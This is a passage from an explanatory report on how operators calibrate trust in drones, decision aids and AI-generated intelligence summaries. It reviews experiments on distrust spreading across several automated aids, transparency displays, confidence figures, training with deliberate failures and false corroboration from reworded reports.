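| All labels from all four drones | 400 | 0 |

Spreading the checks evenly across the four drones wastes three-quarters of them on the three drones that make no mistakes. Checking every photograph is safe, but at 2.5 seconds each, the 300 needless checks take twelve and a half minutes. Grounding all four drones would also avoid the errors, but it would lose 370 correct labels.

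But one drone's fault is sometimes evidence about the others. If the cause is a bug in software that all four run, an operator who checks only drone 1 will accept about 90 wrong labels from the other three. An operator who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of such a bug should expect the other drones to be right 94% of the time (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70%), and so should trust them somewhat less. Shaw makes the related point that judging components separately may be more accurate only if their functions really differ. So operators whose trust spreads from one aid to another in an experiment are not necessarily being unreasonable.

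### Experiments with several aids

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people follow a moving target on a screen, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression of both aids instead of judging each separately.

In a journal paper published the following year, Keller and Rice used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, recount that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one beside it. They also note two limits: the sample was small and came from one university, and the unreliable aid made up half the system because there were only two gauges.

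Later experiments by Rice and others increased the number of reliable aids. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, dropped the flying task, and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, with at most one unreliable aid, which was right 70% of the time. People still treated the aids as a group in both studies. In the second study, the effect was stronger for false alarms than for misses. Since the effect occurred even without the flying task, a lack of spare attention can't fully explain it.

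If seven aids are perfect and one is 70% reliable, their average reliability is about 96%. Someone who trusts all eight at that level trusts the good ones about 4 points too little and the bad one about 26 points too much. So in a large group, treating every member alike barely lowers trust in the good members but leaves trust in the bad one much too high.

Shaw's drone experiment is closer to the situation operators face, because the faulty drone flew with three perfect ones. The students could accept a drone's label or open the photograph to check it first. Those given neither accuracy figures nor feedback trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Students given both rated the faulty drone lower, but their answers were barely better.

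Shaw treats the uniform ratings as evidence of system-wide trust. Another explanation is that the uninformed students didn't know which drone was making the mistakes, and so had good reason to trust all four equally. They saw each photograph only briefly, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The informed students are the better test, and their results were mixed.

Rice and colleagues used two online surveys of Americans to study who is most likely to lose trust in working devices when another device fails. One survey described a flight to 94 people, some of whom read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. The other described a rental car trip to 120 people, some of whom read that the low-fuel light was faulty. Compared with people who read the same story without the fault, these participants reported less trust even in devices that had not failed, such as the autopilot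 or the antilock brakes. Bad feelings about failing devices were the only factor that predicted who lost the most trust, accounting for 21% of the variation in one survey and 18% in the other. Age, income, education and experience of automation did not predict it.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than the gauge experiments. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop learns something about how the airline maintains its aircraft and has no other information about the autopilot, so it may be reasonable to trust the autopilot less. An operator who has watched drone 3 label a hundred vehicles correctly has direct evidence of how well that drone works.

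### Fighter pilots and a faulty drone

Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues, from the US Air Force and two contractors, tested whether the effect also occurs in people who might do this work. They studied 13 active and retired fighter pilots with many hours in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*).

In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, each pilot flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. The drones made no errors in two of the missions, but in the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the lag, after which an air battle manager told the pilot about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike an important ground target.

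The pilots also rated their trust, their mental workload and the severity of the error on seven-point scales. The researchers made all four drones the same type in some missions and mixed two types, called SNAKE and LION, in others, to see whether differences between drones would help pilots judge them separately.

One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Mixing drone types made no detectable difference either, though Lyons thought the missions may have given pilots too little reason to care about type. The pilots reported more workload from the unreliable drone and less from drones they trusted more.

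The researchers credit the pilots' expertise. Fighter pilots know what formation flying should look like, so they can tell one drone that is out of place from three that are in position. This is plausible, but no novices flew the same missions, so the study can't separate the pilots' skill from the ease of the task. Only one drone lagged, the lag was visible, and pilots who missed it were soon told, so their task was much easier than that of Shaw's uninformed students.

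The pilots' choice of a drone for the strike is also weak evidence about the pull-down effect. A pilot who had come to distrust all four drones still had to pick one, and would probably pick one that hadn't lagged. The evidence against the effect is therefore mainly the trust ratings. With 13 people, a simple comparison of two ratings from each would need a large difference, about 0.85 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could have missed a moderate pull-down. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication and warned against relying on one study.

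The student and pilot results are compatible if people judge aids separately when they can see which one failed, and rely on a general impression when they can't. A test would need to give pilots and novices the same task, with an obvious fault for some people in each group and a hidden fault for the rest.

### How trust passes between people

Trust between people and trust in machines influence each other, according to *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*. An operator may try a drone because a colleague recommends it, then trust the colleague less if it fails.

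Guo, Yang and Shi give a formula for part of this process in *TIP* (2023), short for trust inference and propagation. They start from the beta model, T = a / (a + b), where a represents the successes and b the failures that the operator has experienced directly. They then add indirect experience, which is a colleague's report of how far they trust the drone. The model assumes that colleagues report honestly.

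Let C be the colleague's trust in the drone and D the operator's trust in the colleague. The operator compares C with their own T:

If C is higher than T, a grows by g × D × (C − T).

If C is lower than T, b grows by h × D × (T − C).

Here g and h are weights for how strongly this operator reacts to good and bad reports. D is the discount, so a report from a colleague the operator doesn't trust at all has no effect.

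Suppose the operator has a = 8 and b = 2 for drone 1, which gives a trust of 0.80. A colleague says they trust it at only 0.30, so the gap is 0.50. If the operator trusts the colleague at 0.9 and h is 10, b grows by 10 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5. The operator's trust drops to 8 / 14.5, or 0.55. Other events would have changed it by different amounts:

| Event | New value of b | New trust |
|---|---|---|
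| The operator sees one failure, with a weight of 3 | 5 | 0.62 |
| A colleague trusted at 0.9 reports 0.30 | 6.5 | 0.55 |
| A colleague trusted at 0.2 reports 0.30 | 3 | 0.73 |
| A colleague trusted at 0.9 reports 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 |

#### How well the model fits

Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people who looked for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each pair completed 15 sessions. The model fitted participants' trust ratings significantly better than a version that used only direct experience.

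This is good evidence that people take account of what their partners think, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Setting g and h to zero gives the simpler version, so the model with the extra weights should fit the same ratings at least as well. Many other rules for using a partner's opinion might also have fit better than the simpler version.

The discount in particular needs more evidence. If it works as modeled, friends should influence each other more than strangers do. In a later experiment of similar design with 64 people, friends trusted each other more than strangers did, but opinions of the drones spread about equally among friends and among strangers.

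*Enabling Team of Teams* (2023), a longer paper on the model, proves that trust converges after repeated direct and indirect experience. The value it converges on can be wrong. For example, if a drone is right 60% of the time and an operator counts its successes and failures equally, the operator's trust would settle at 0.60 from direct experience alone. If g is 5 and a colleague whom the operator trusts at 0.8 also says after every label that the drone deserves a trust of 0.90, the operator's trust settles at 0.75.

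### When a colleague's opinion improves calibration

A colleague's opinion of a drone helps an operator most when the colleague has seen much more of its work. Suppose a drone is right 70% of the time and the operator has seen it label five vehicles. The operator's estimate of its accuracy from so few cases will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. If a colleague has seen it label 45 others and they pool their results, the typical error falls to about 6 points. The colleague's experience also has to come from similar conditions. If the drone's camera fails only at night, a colleague who flew it by day may honestly recommend it and mislead operators who fly it at night.

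The TIP formula does not account for how much the colleague has seen, so a trust of 0.30 has the same effect after three labels as after three hundred. It also leaves a and b unchanged when the colleague's trust equals the operator's, although a second opinion from separate experience should make the operator surer of their own. If real operators behave like the formula, they will give a confident newcomer too much influence and get too little reassurance from a veteran who agrees with them.

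A single mistake can then spread through a unit. Suppose an operator sees two bad labels from drone 1 and blames drone 3, which has never been wrong. With a = 8, b = 2 and a weight of 3 for each failure, the operator's trust in drone 3 falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The operator tells five colleagues, who also started at 0.80 and trust the operator at 0.9. With h at 10, their trust in the drone falls to 0.63. If each of the six is 70% sure of their own judgement, they all stop using drone 3, though five of them have never seen it make even an apparent error. If they no longer see its results, they are unlikely to discover the mistake. Anyone who asks them about drone 3 will hear six low opinions that all come from one operator's mistake.

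Good opinions can spread in the same way. *On the effect of augmented-reality multi-user interfaces and shared mental models* (2024) compared 37 people's trust in a four-legged robot. Among people who worked alone, trust ratings differed noticeably between those with a reliable robot and those with an unreliable one. The difference was smaller when people with an unreliable robot worked in a group through a shared augmented-reality display. The researchers see this as a promising way to manage and calibrate trust. But the group's robot was still unreliable, so if the display brought people's trust closer to what a reliable robot deserves, it may have made that trust less accurate.

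In a military unit, rank makes the assumption that reports are honest doubtful. A junior operator may praise a drone because the commander chose it, and colleagues who respect that operator will then trust the drone more. D should also measure how well the colleague judges drones, but in practice it may reflect how long two people have served together, as it did on the *Vincennes*.

Colleagues can avoid some of these problems by sharing what they saw as well as what they think. If an operator says "Drone 3 got two trucks wrong last night" rather than just "I don't trust drone 3", the next operator can pull up the two photographs and find that both came from drone 1.

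## What displays and training do to calibration

The operator who blamed drone 3 for drone 1's mistakes didn't know which drone had taken the photographs. A display that showed this beside each label might have prevented the error, as might training operators to check where a bad label came from before warning their colleagues. But a display can also show false information, and training can teach operators to trust a machine in conditions it can't handle.

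### The three levels of transparency

Transparency is what a machine shows about its purpose, reasoning, confidence and limits. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted this information into three levels for the US Army Research Laboratory. They based the levels on a theory of how people keep track of a situation, by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For the air-defence software, the levels might look like this:

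| Level | What the machine shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing or proposing | Track is hostile, recommend firing |
| 2 | Why | No friendly reply, and speed and height match a bomber |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | In range in 60 seconds, 70% chance that the label is right |

A machine doesn't have to show all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and expected outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) notes that nobody had tested this.

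Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust when it shows operators more about an unreliable machine. They judge a display by whether operators accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An operator who rejects wrong advice can still reach a wrong answer. For example, someone may correctly doubt that a track is a ballistic missile, but then decide that it is an enemy bomber when it is a friendly jet.

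### How each level affects decisions

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the levels with people directing several unmanned vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, 2016). For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Participants did eight missions with each version of the display. In three of them, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Participants received this kind of information in messages, so they could catch the agent's mistakes.

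The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara, and the other two follow from the agent being right in five missions out of eight:

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong | Right decisions overall | Accepted the plan overall |
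|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Participants accepted the agent's plan about equally often with all three displays, but they made better decisions with the fuller displays because they accepted it in the right missions. Measuring only how often people followed the agent would have suggested that the displays made almost no difference.

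When participants saw only the plans, they did little better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have been right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the reasons for a plan helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad plans. Response time and workload did not increase as the display showed more information.

#### When more information doesn't help

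Later work suggests that fuller displays do sometimes slow responses. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes, describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues with a slightly different interface. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond. Mercado's participants were college students under no real threat. If an operator has a minute to decide, ten extra seconds of reading could leave no time to call a colleague.

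Extra detail can also make decisions worse. In another experiment in the review, participants guided a convoy with advice from a program called RoboLeader, which was right in four of its six suggestions per scenario. One group learned only that the program recommended a new route. A second group was also given the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third was given the reason plus the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

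Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions than either other group. They also reported less trust in RoboLeader, so lower trust went with better decisions here. The benefit disappeared when participants also saw the report's age.

Operators need a report's age to judge whether it is still true, but the age alone isn't enough, which may explain this result. Participants who saw "one hour" had to estimate whether the fog had cleared from how long fog usually lasts there, while also watching for threats and answering messages. A display that gave the probability that the fog was still there would spare them that estimate, though this experiment didn't test one.

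In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants could see information about both routes. Explanations helped them little, and seemed to harm the decisions of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the operator can't already see.

In a third programme, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot better when its display included predictions, but showing how uncertain those predictions were brought no further benefit. One difference from Mercado's experiment is that these participants monitored the robot instead of choosing between its plans. Knowing that a machine is unsure may help most when the operator can choose another option.

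### Average reliability, confidence and reasons

A machine can show how often it is right in general, how sure it is of one answer, or why it gave that answer. Each helps with a different decision:

| Display | What it helps the operator decide | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability: "right on 80% of tracks" | How cautious to be in general | The figure comes from conditions like the present ones |
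| Confidence in this case: "62% sure of this label" | Which labels to check | Confidence is higher for right labels than for wrong ones, and the operator can do better on the doubtful ones |
| Reasons: "hostile because it sent no friendly reply" | Whether the machine has missed something | The reasons are the machine's real ones, and the operator knows or can find out something about them |

Showing operators the software's average reliability can improve how they rely on it, as it did in Neyedli's experiment with combat identification displays, but they can't use the average to tell which labels are wrong. If the software is right on 80% of tracks, the display shows 80% beside both a mislabelled friendly jet and a correctly identified bomber.

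A confidence figure can separate these two tracks, but it doesn't show which evidence the software used. Suppose the colleague at the next battery has said that the jet's radio and transponder are dead. If the display shows that the software classified the jet as hostile because it got no friendly reply, the operator can see that the missing reply is now weak evidence. From "90% sure" alone, the operator can't tell whether the figure accounts for a dead transponder.

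An operator who can see a machine's reasons can also correct it. The 2018 review gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them is unimportant, and can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. Without the agent's reasons, the operator might never realise that the plan could be better.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

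Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks, 60 clear and 40 jammed. It gets 57 of the clear tracks right (95%) and 23 of the jammed ones (57.5%). The operator can correctly identify 75% of either kind by hand. The operator accepts the aid's label when the display shows high confidence and identifies the track by hand when it shows low confidence.

| What the display shows | Labels accepted | Tracks identified by hand | Right answers |
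|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence figure, so the operator accepts everything | 80 of 100 right | None | 80 |
| High confidence on clear tracks, low on jammed ones | 57 of 60 right | 30 of 40 right | 87 |
| High confidence on 60 tracks chosen at random | 48 of 60 right | 30 of 40 right | 78 |
| High confidence on jammed tracks, low on clear ones | 23 of 40 right | 45 of 60 right | 68 |

With the reversed display, the operator trusts the least reliable labels and doubts the most reliable ones. They would get 12 more tracks right if the display showed no confidence figure.

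An inflated confidence figure can do harm even when it is higher for the more reliable labels. If a display shows 99% for the clear tracks when the true figure is 95%, the operator will still know which labels to accept. But a crew with orders to fire only above 98% will fire on those tracks, even though they fall below the threshold.

Even an accurate confidence figure is useful only if the operator has a better alternative. If the operator can identify only 55% of the jammed tracks by hand, the accurate display leads to 79 right answers, one fewer than accepting every label. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which showing an AI's confidence improved people's trust calibration but not their decisions. The lack of a better alternative may help explain that result.

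Lebiere and colleagues warn that an adversary may also tamper with these cues, for example by making the machine less accurate without changing what it shows about its own performance.

#### Pilots with a misleading score

In Mercado's experiment, the explanations of the agent's plans were always accurate. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when the display is wrong. They put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where each directed four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet in the cockpit showed how likely each track was to be a real target rather than a decoy, as a percentage score. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but they could check it against each drone's sensor data.

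Each participant flew four missions with up to five tracks each. The scores were right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third, they were right for three tracks and then wrong for two, and in the fourth they were wrong for three and then right for two. After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been correct.

Trust averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the two missions where the scores were right at first, and 2.37 in the two where they were wrong at first. Participants also identified fewer tracks correctly in the missions that began with wrong scores, even though they could check the sensor data.

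Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. But the mission that started well had three correct scores and the one that started badly had two, so some of the difference in trust between them may reflect overall accuracy.

### Adjusting advice during the task

A fixed display shows the same kind of information to operators who trust the machine too much and those who trust it too little. Some researchers want software to estimate this error in trust during the task and correct it.

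Henrique and Santos start with a measure of miscalibration:

T = reward from the best possible answers − reward from the team's actual answers

If each right answer earns one point and a team gets 80 of 100 tracks right, T is 20. T can include errors that better-placed trust would not have prevented. If the operator and the aid were both wrong on eight of the 20 missed tracks, at most 12 of the lost points came from trusting the wrong one.

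To reduce T, they use a contextual bandit, a program that learns from experience which option brings the best reward in each situation. The program takes in the facts of the case, each team member's opinion and the team's provisional answer, then estimates the best answer and marks each opinion as one to trust or not. If it estimates that a track is friendly, it marks the software's "hostile" as not to be trusted and the colleague's "friendly" as to be trusted, for that track only.

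Henrique and Santos tested three versions of the program on data from existing studies in which people made decisions with AI help. The program's choices earned 10% to 38% more reward than the participants' choices. The participants didn't see its advice when they made their decisions, so the result doesn't show that they would have followed it. An operator who sees the indicator must also decide how far to trust it.

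#### Why the program needs prompt feedback

A bandit algorithm learns from the reward that follows each decision, so it learns nothing from a track that nobody ever identifies. Late feedback also makes its advice out of date. If it takes a day to confirm what each track was and the enemy starts jamming tonight, the algorithm's advice will be based on tracks from before the jamming all night.

These programs may also need to experiment. One of the three versions, called LinUCB, adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.70 for "hostile", based on many similar cases, and 0.60 for "friendly", based on few. If the bonuses are 0.02 for "hostile" and 0.15 for "friendly", the totals are 0.72 and 0.75, so the program chooses "friendly" and learns from the result. A website can take this risk when it chooses which news story to show. A missile battery would have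 to learn in exercises or from old records.

#### Brain signals and the timing of advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, looked for signs of misplaced trust before an outcome is known. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a simulated landscape as seen from a drone. When an object appeared, they had two and a half seconds to decide whether it was a target. An AI assistant marked the object red for a target or blue for a non-target. The assistant came in two versions, one faster and the other more accurate.

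While participants did this, the researchers recorded electrical activity in their brains. They then trained a program to work out from these signals whether the person had seen a target, whichever button the person pressed.

| Share of right answers | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, when the assistant was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants, when the assistant was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
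| Program reading brain signals, when the assistant was wrong | 70.1% | 75.8% |

Participants were still right half the time when the fast assistant gave wrong advice, so the researchers overstate the effect when they say it caused "blind compliance". There were only two possible answers, so someone who always followed wrong advice would never be right. Wrong advice did less harm when it came later, perhaps because people had already formed their own view. The two assistants also differed in accuracy, so the experiment can't show that timing alone made the difference.

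The researchers also combined the recordings into simulated teams. When the fast assistant was wrong, teams of eight made the right decision 74% of the time using button presses alone and 82% when the program added brain signals. When the slow assistant was wrong, teams of eight were right every time using button presses alone.

That last figure is higher than the roughly 73% accuracy expected from a simple majority vote of eight people who were each right 61% of the time and made independent errors. The simulation weighted answers by how quickly people responded, which may explain much of the difference. The participants never worked together, and the researchers did all the analysis afterwards. The more than 11 million simulated decisions came from only 17 people.

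Delaying the machine's label by a second or two, so that the operator can form an opinion first, would be a much cheaper remedy. Participants did no worse with the slow assistant when it was right, so the delay is worth testing with equally accurate assistants. It would suit a drone search better than a missile attack, where a second may matter.

### Training operators for failures

Training can prepare operators for a machine's mistakes. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of doing this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team secretly worked for the researchers and played an autonomous agent.

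Some teams had coordination training, which taught them to pass on information at the right moment. Others had trust-calibration training, which emphasised the agent's shortcomings, and the rest had control training. During the missions, the researchers made both the automation and the agent fail.

Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Teams with trust-calibration training reported steadier trust in the agent over time, but performed no better than the control teams. They may have kept their trust because they already expected failures, which would be a sign of good calibration. But a team can expect failures without knowing how to complete the mission when one happens. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, since it divided thirty teams among three kinds of training.

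The best training would probably teach operators to recognise a failure and have them practise what to do next. If an aircraft is misclassified as a missile, for example, they might learn to notice that it is flying like a jet, hold fire and call the next battery.

#### Why exercises need deliberate failures

Ordinary practice may not include enough failures to learn from. Patriot crews, for example, never trained for the misclassifications that killed three airmen. If an aid is right 95% of the time, an operator who trains on 20 tracks has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. If a particular fault affects one track in a hundred, the same operator has an 82% chance of not encountering it, and would need about 300 tracks to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

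Instructors therefore have to add failures on purpose, but operators may come to trust the aid too little if it fails on a third of the tracks in training and on 5% in service. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling operators the real failure rate and explaining that the exercise contains extra failures.

The failures in training should also occur under the conditions that cause them in service, such as jamming, so that operators learn when to check the system. Some exercises should include a confidence display that is wrong, since crews who have practised only with an accurate one may never think to question it.

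### Research with soldiers and drone operators

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers, but some researchers have begun to study people with more relevant experience. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Eleven had served in the military, but only five had worked as a drone pilot or sensor operator.

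The software recommended flight paths, and their quality switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could inspect each path before accepting or rejecting it, or decide without looking. They could also rate their trust at any time during the mission. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved as if they trusted the software. They did worse at the rescue task when they had more drones to manage.

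Running trust ratings like these could let a display show more evidence when an operator seems too trusting. But the software would also need information about the quality of the flight paths, because a high rating is appropriate only when the paths are good. In the experiment, the researchers knew the quality because they had set it themselves. Software that had this information during a real mission could stop recommending the poor paths.

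In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe an American military programme that studies soldiers using AI-enabled weapons. The Department of Defense set up a centre in 2023 to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust. As part of its work, researchers collected data from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. They also wrote a trust questionnaire specifically for AI weapons.

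The researchers accompanied soldiers on a live exercise and recorded the problems they had with the equipment. They then built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and systems. This should let them repeat a failure many times, even one too dangerous to cause in the field. Any difference in how soldiers react to the same failure in the two settings would also show how far simulator results apply in the field.

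### Why test results depend on conditions

A machine's test score depends on which cases the testers included. Suppose an aid is right on 98% of clear tracks and 60% of jammed ones. If 5% of the test tracks are jammed, it scores 96%, which is accurate for nights with the same share of jamming. On a night when the enemy jams 20% of tracks, it will be right only 90% of the time, and if the enemy jams them all, 60%.

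In 2021, Konaev and colleagues gave a civilian example of this problem. One of Uber's self-driving cars had killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the driving system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but was much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. Konaev and colleagues called for more research on trust under operational conditions, where such surprises are more likely.

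Displays and training can leave operators trusting a machine too much when conditions change. A confidence figure that was accurate on clear tracks may be far too high under jamming, because the program that calculates it may have been developed without data from jammed tracks. Operators who have trained only on clear nights will have learned to trust that figure.

Test reports should therefore give separate results for each condition. Operators who know that the aid is right 98% of the time in clear conditions but only 60% under jamming know to start checking its labels when jamming starts. An overall figure of 96% gives them no reason to change their behaviour. If nobody has tested the aid under the current conditions, the display should show that instead of a percentage, much as an intelligence officer rates a report 6 when nobody can judge its truth.

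## When one system is source, processor and teammate

The air-defence operator could deal with the clerk, the colleague and the radar software separately, but some newer systems do the work of all three. Suppose headquarters flies a drone over the airfield where the clerk works. At 17:00 its camera films twelve long crates on trucks. Software classifies the crates as decoys, combines that finding with other reports and writes a summary for the battery: "Enemy very likely to fly decoys on the northern route tonight." It then recommends that the battery save its long-range missiles for a later wave, which could let a real bomber through if the recommendation is wrong.

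The operator receives one paragraph, but five kinds of work went into it, and each needs a different judgement:

| Step | Role | What the operator should judge | Cue the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films the airfield | Source | When and where the camera looked, and what it could make out | What lay outside the frame |
| Classifies the crates | Automated aid | How often it is right about crates like these, in this light | How close the second-likeliest label came |
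| Merges the reports | Analyst | Which reports are independent, and how old each one is | The letters, numbers and times on the originals |
| Writes the summary | Colleague giving a briefing | Whether the wording goes further than the evidence | Hesitation in the colleague's voice |
| Proposes an action | Adviser | How much harm each kind of error would do | Where the findings stop and the advice begins |

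An intelligence officer who did these jobs by hand would also leave things out, but the operator can phone the officer and ask which parts came from the clerk. If the operator types the same question into the system, it may give a fluent answer that doesn't match how it produced the summary.

Doubt can also disappear between one step and the next. Say the classifier gives a 70% chance that the crates hold decoys. If they do, the chance that decoys will fly tonight is 0.8, and if they hold something else it is 0.1. The overall chance is then:

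0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

If the classifier passes on only the word "decoys", the next program treats that label as certain and calculates a probability of 0.8. The operator then reads "very likely" about something only a little more likely than not. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, an Alan Turing Institute study, that errors can accumulate in unforeseen ways when one model works on the output of another.

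Hughes and her co-authors also give good reasons to use such systems. Analysts have far more data than they can read, and time pressure already forces them to look only at the sources they expect to matter most. Software can search the rest. They cite an estimate by Mitchel and colleagues (2019) that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. An intelligence service that refuses this help may miss a warning already in its own files.

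### Trying to grade a machine's report

Suppose an intelligence officer has to rate the drone system's summary with a letter and a number. The system drew on its own footage, the clerk's B3 warning, an anonymous post about trucks near the airfield, and a summary from a neighbouring brigade. The brigade's summary was also based on the clerk's warning, but doesn't mention it.

The letter should describe the source's record. In tests, the classifier was right about 95% of vehicles by day, which might justify a B, but nobody has tested it on crates. The officer could write F because this version of the software is new. That would be honest, but it would leave out everything the officer knows about the clerk. A C would be roughly right but would give the operator almost no information.

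The number is no easier to choose than the letter. Three other reports agree with the footage, and that suggests a 1, "confirmed by other sources". An officer who isn't sure the reports are independent should write 2, and one who notices that the brigade was repeating the clerk might write 3. Both characters of a C2 rating are defensible, but the operator still can't tell from it that the footage showed only crates, that software guessed their contents, or that the word "tonight" came from the clerk.

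The code works better on the separate statements:

| Statement | Where it came from | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve long crates were on trucks at 17:00 | Footage that a person can look at | B2 |
| The crates hold decoys | A classifier that nobody has tested on crates | F3 |
| The enemy will use them tonight | The clerk | B3 |
| Save the long-range missiles | The system's proposal | None |

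The last row has no grade because a proposal isn't true or false in the way a report is. The operator could believe every statement in the rows above and still reject the advice, if sparing a bomber would be much worse than wasting missiles on decoys.

#### Why a machine's record goes out of date

Even a well-earned letter grade may not stay accurate. The clerk's skill changes slowly, but an engineer can replace the classifier overnight, and the new version may handle crates better and camouflage nets worse. The old grade will probably stay in use because the system's name hasn't changed.

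A short trial of the new version proves little. Even if it labels 20 crates in a row correctly, it could still be wrong about one crate in seven, because a classifier with that error rate has about a 5% chance of such a run. But engineers can test the new version on thousands of stored images before anyone relies on it, provided they didn't train it on those images.

Software can become less accurate without any update, because the world changes and no longer matches the data it was trained on. The enemy might switch to shorter crates, for example. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Vela and others (2022) in which models degraded over time in 91% of cases. A language model (software that generates text) may also give different answers to "What is in these crates?" and "Could these crates hold decoys?", so its record with one kind of question is only partial evidence of how well it will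 answer the other.

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to rate the model itself. Analysts would summarize its technical test results as two ratings, one for accuracy and one for historic consistency, then combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help determine the wording of the final assessment, through a British scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.

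This would at least force someone to look up the test results. But both ratings would describe how the model has performed, so they would resemble the Admiralty Code's letter more than its number. A consistently accurate model can still write a false summary from a false report. A single rating also hides any difference between the model's accuracy by day and by night.

### False corroboration

Two reports that agree are worth more than one only if the second adds something. As before, the odds of decoys start at 3 to 7, and the clerk's warning multiplies them by 8. Suppose an equally good source, with no link to the clerk, then sends another warning:

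| Reports | Odds of decoys | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| The clerk's warning | 24 to 7 | 0.77 |
| The clerk's warning and an independent one | 192 to 7 | 0.96 |
| The clerk's warning and a machine's restatement of it | 24 to 7 | 0.77 |

The restatement does not change the odds, because the machine would have produced it whether or not the clerk was right. If the battery has orders to save its missiles only when the chance of decoys is above 90%, a crew that mistakes the restatement for a second source will follow the proposal when it should not, because it will think the chance of being wrong is 4% when it is actually 23%.

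The crew may not know which kind of report it has. Say there is a one-in-five chance that the second report merely restates the first. A copy is certain to mention decoys, while an independent source mentions them 80% of the time when they are coming and 10% of the time when they aren't. The second report then multiplies the odds by:

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.84 / 0.28 = 3

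So a fairly small suspicion of copying cuts the second report's multiplier from 8 to 3, for a probability of 0.91. An even chance of copying cuts the multiplier to about 1.6 and the probability to 0.85.

People have always repeated each other's reports, as the watch on the *Vincennes* may have done. Machines make repetition harder to spot because they reword what they repeat. The same odd spelling mistake in two messages reveals a common origin, but a language model will reword the clerk's warning, correct the spelling and add background. If its summary goes into a shared database, another unit's system may summarise it again. An operator who counted the clerk's warning and three restatements as four sources would put the chance of decoys above 0.999.

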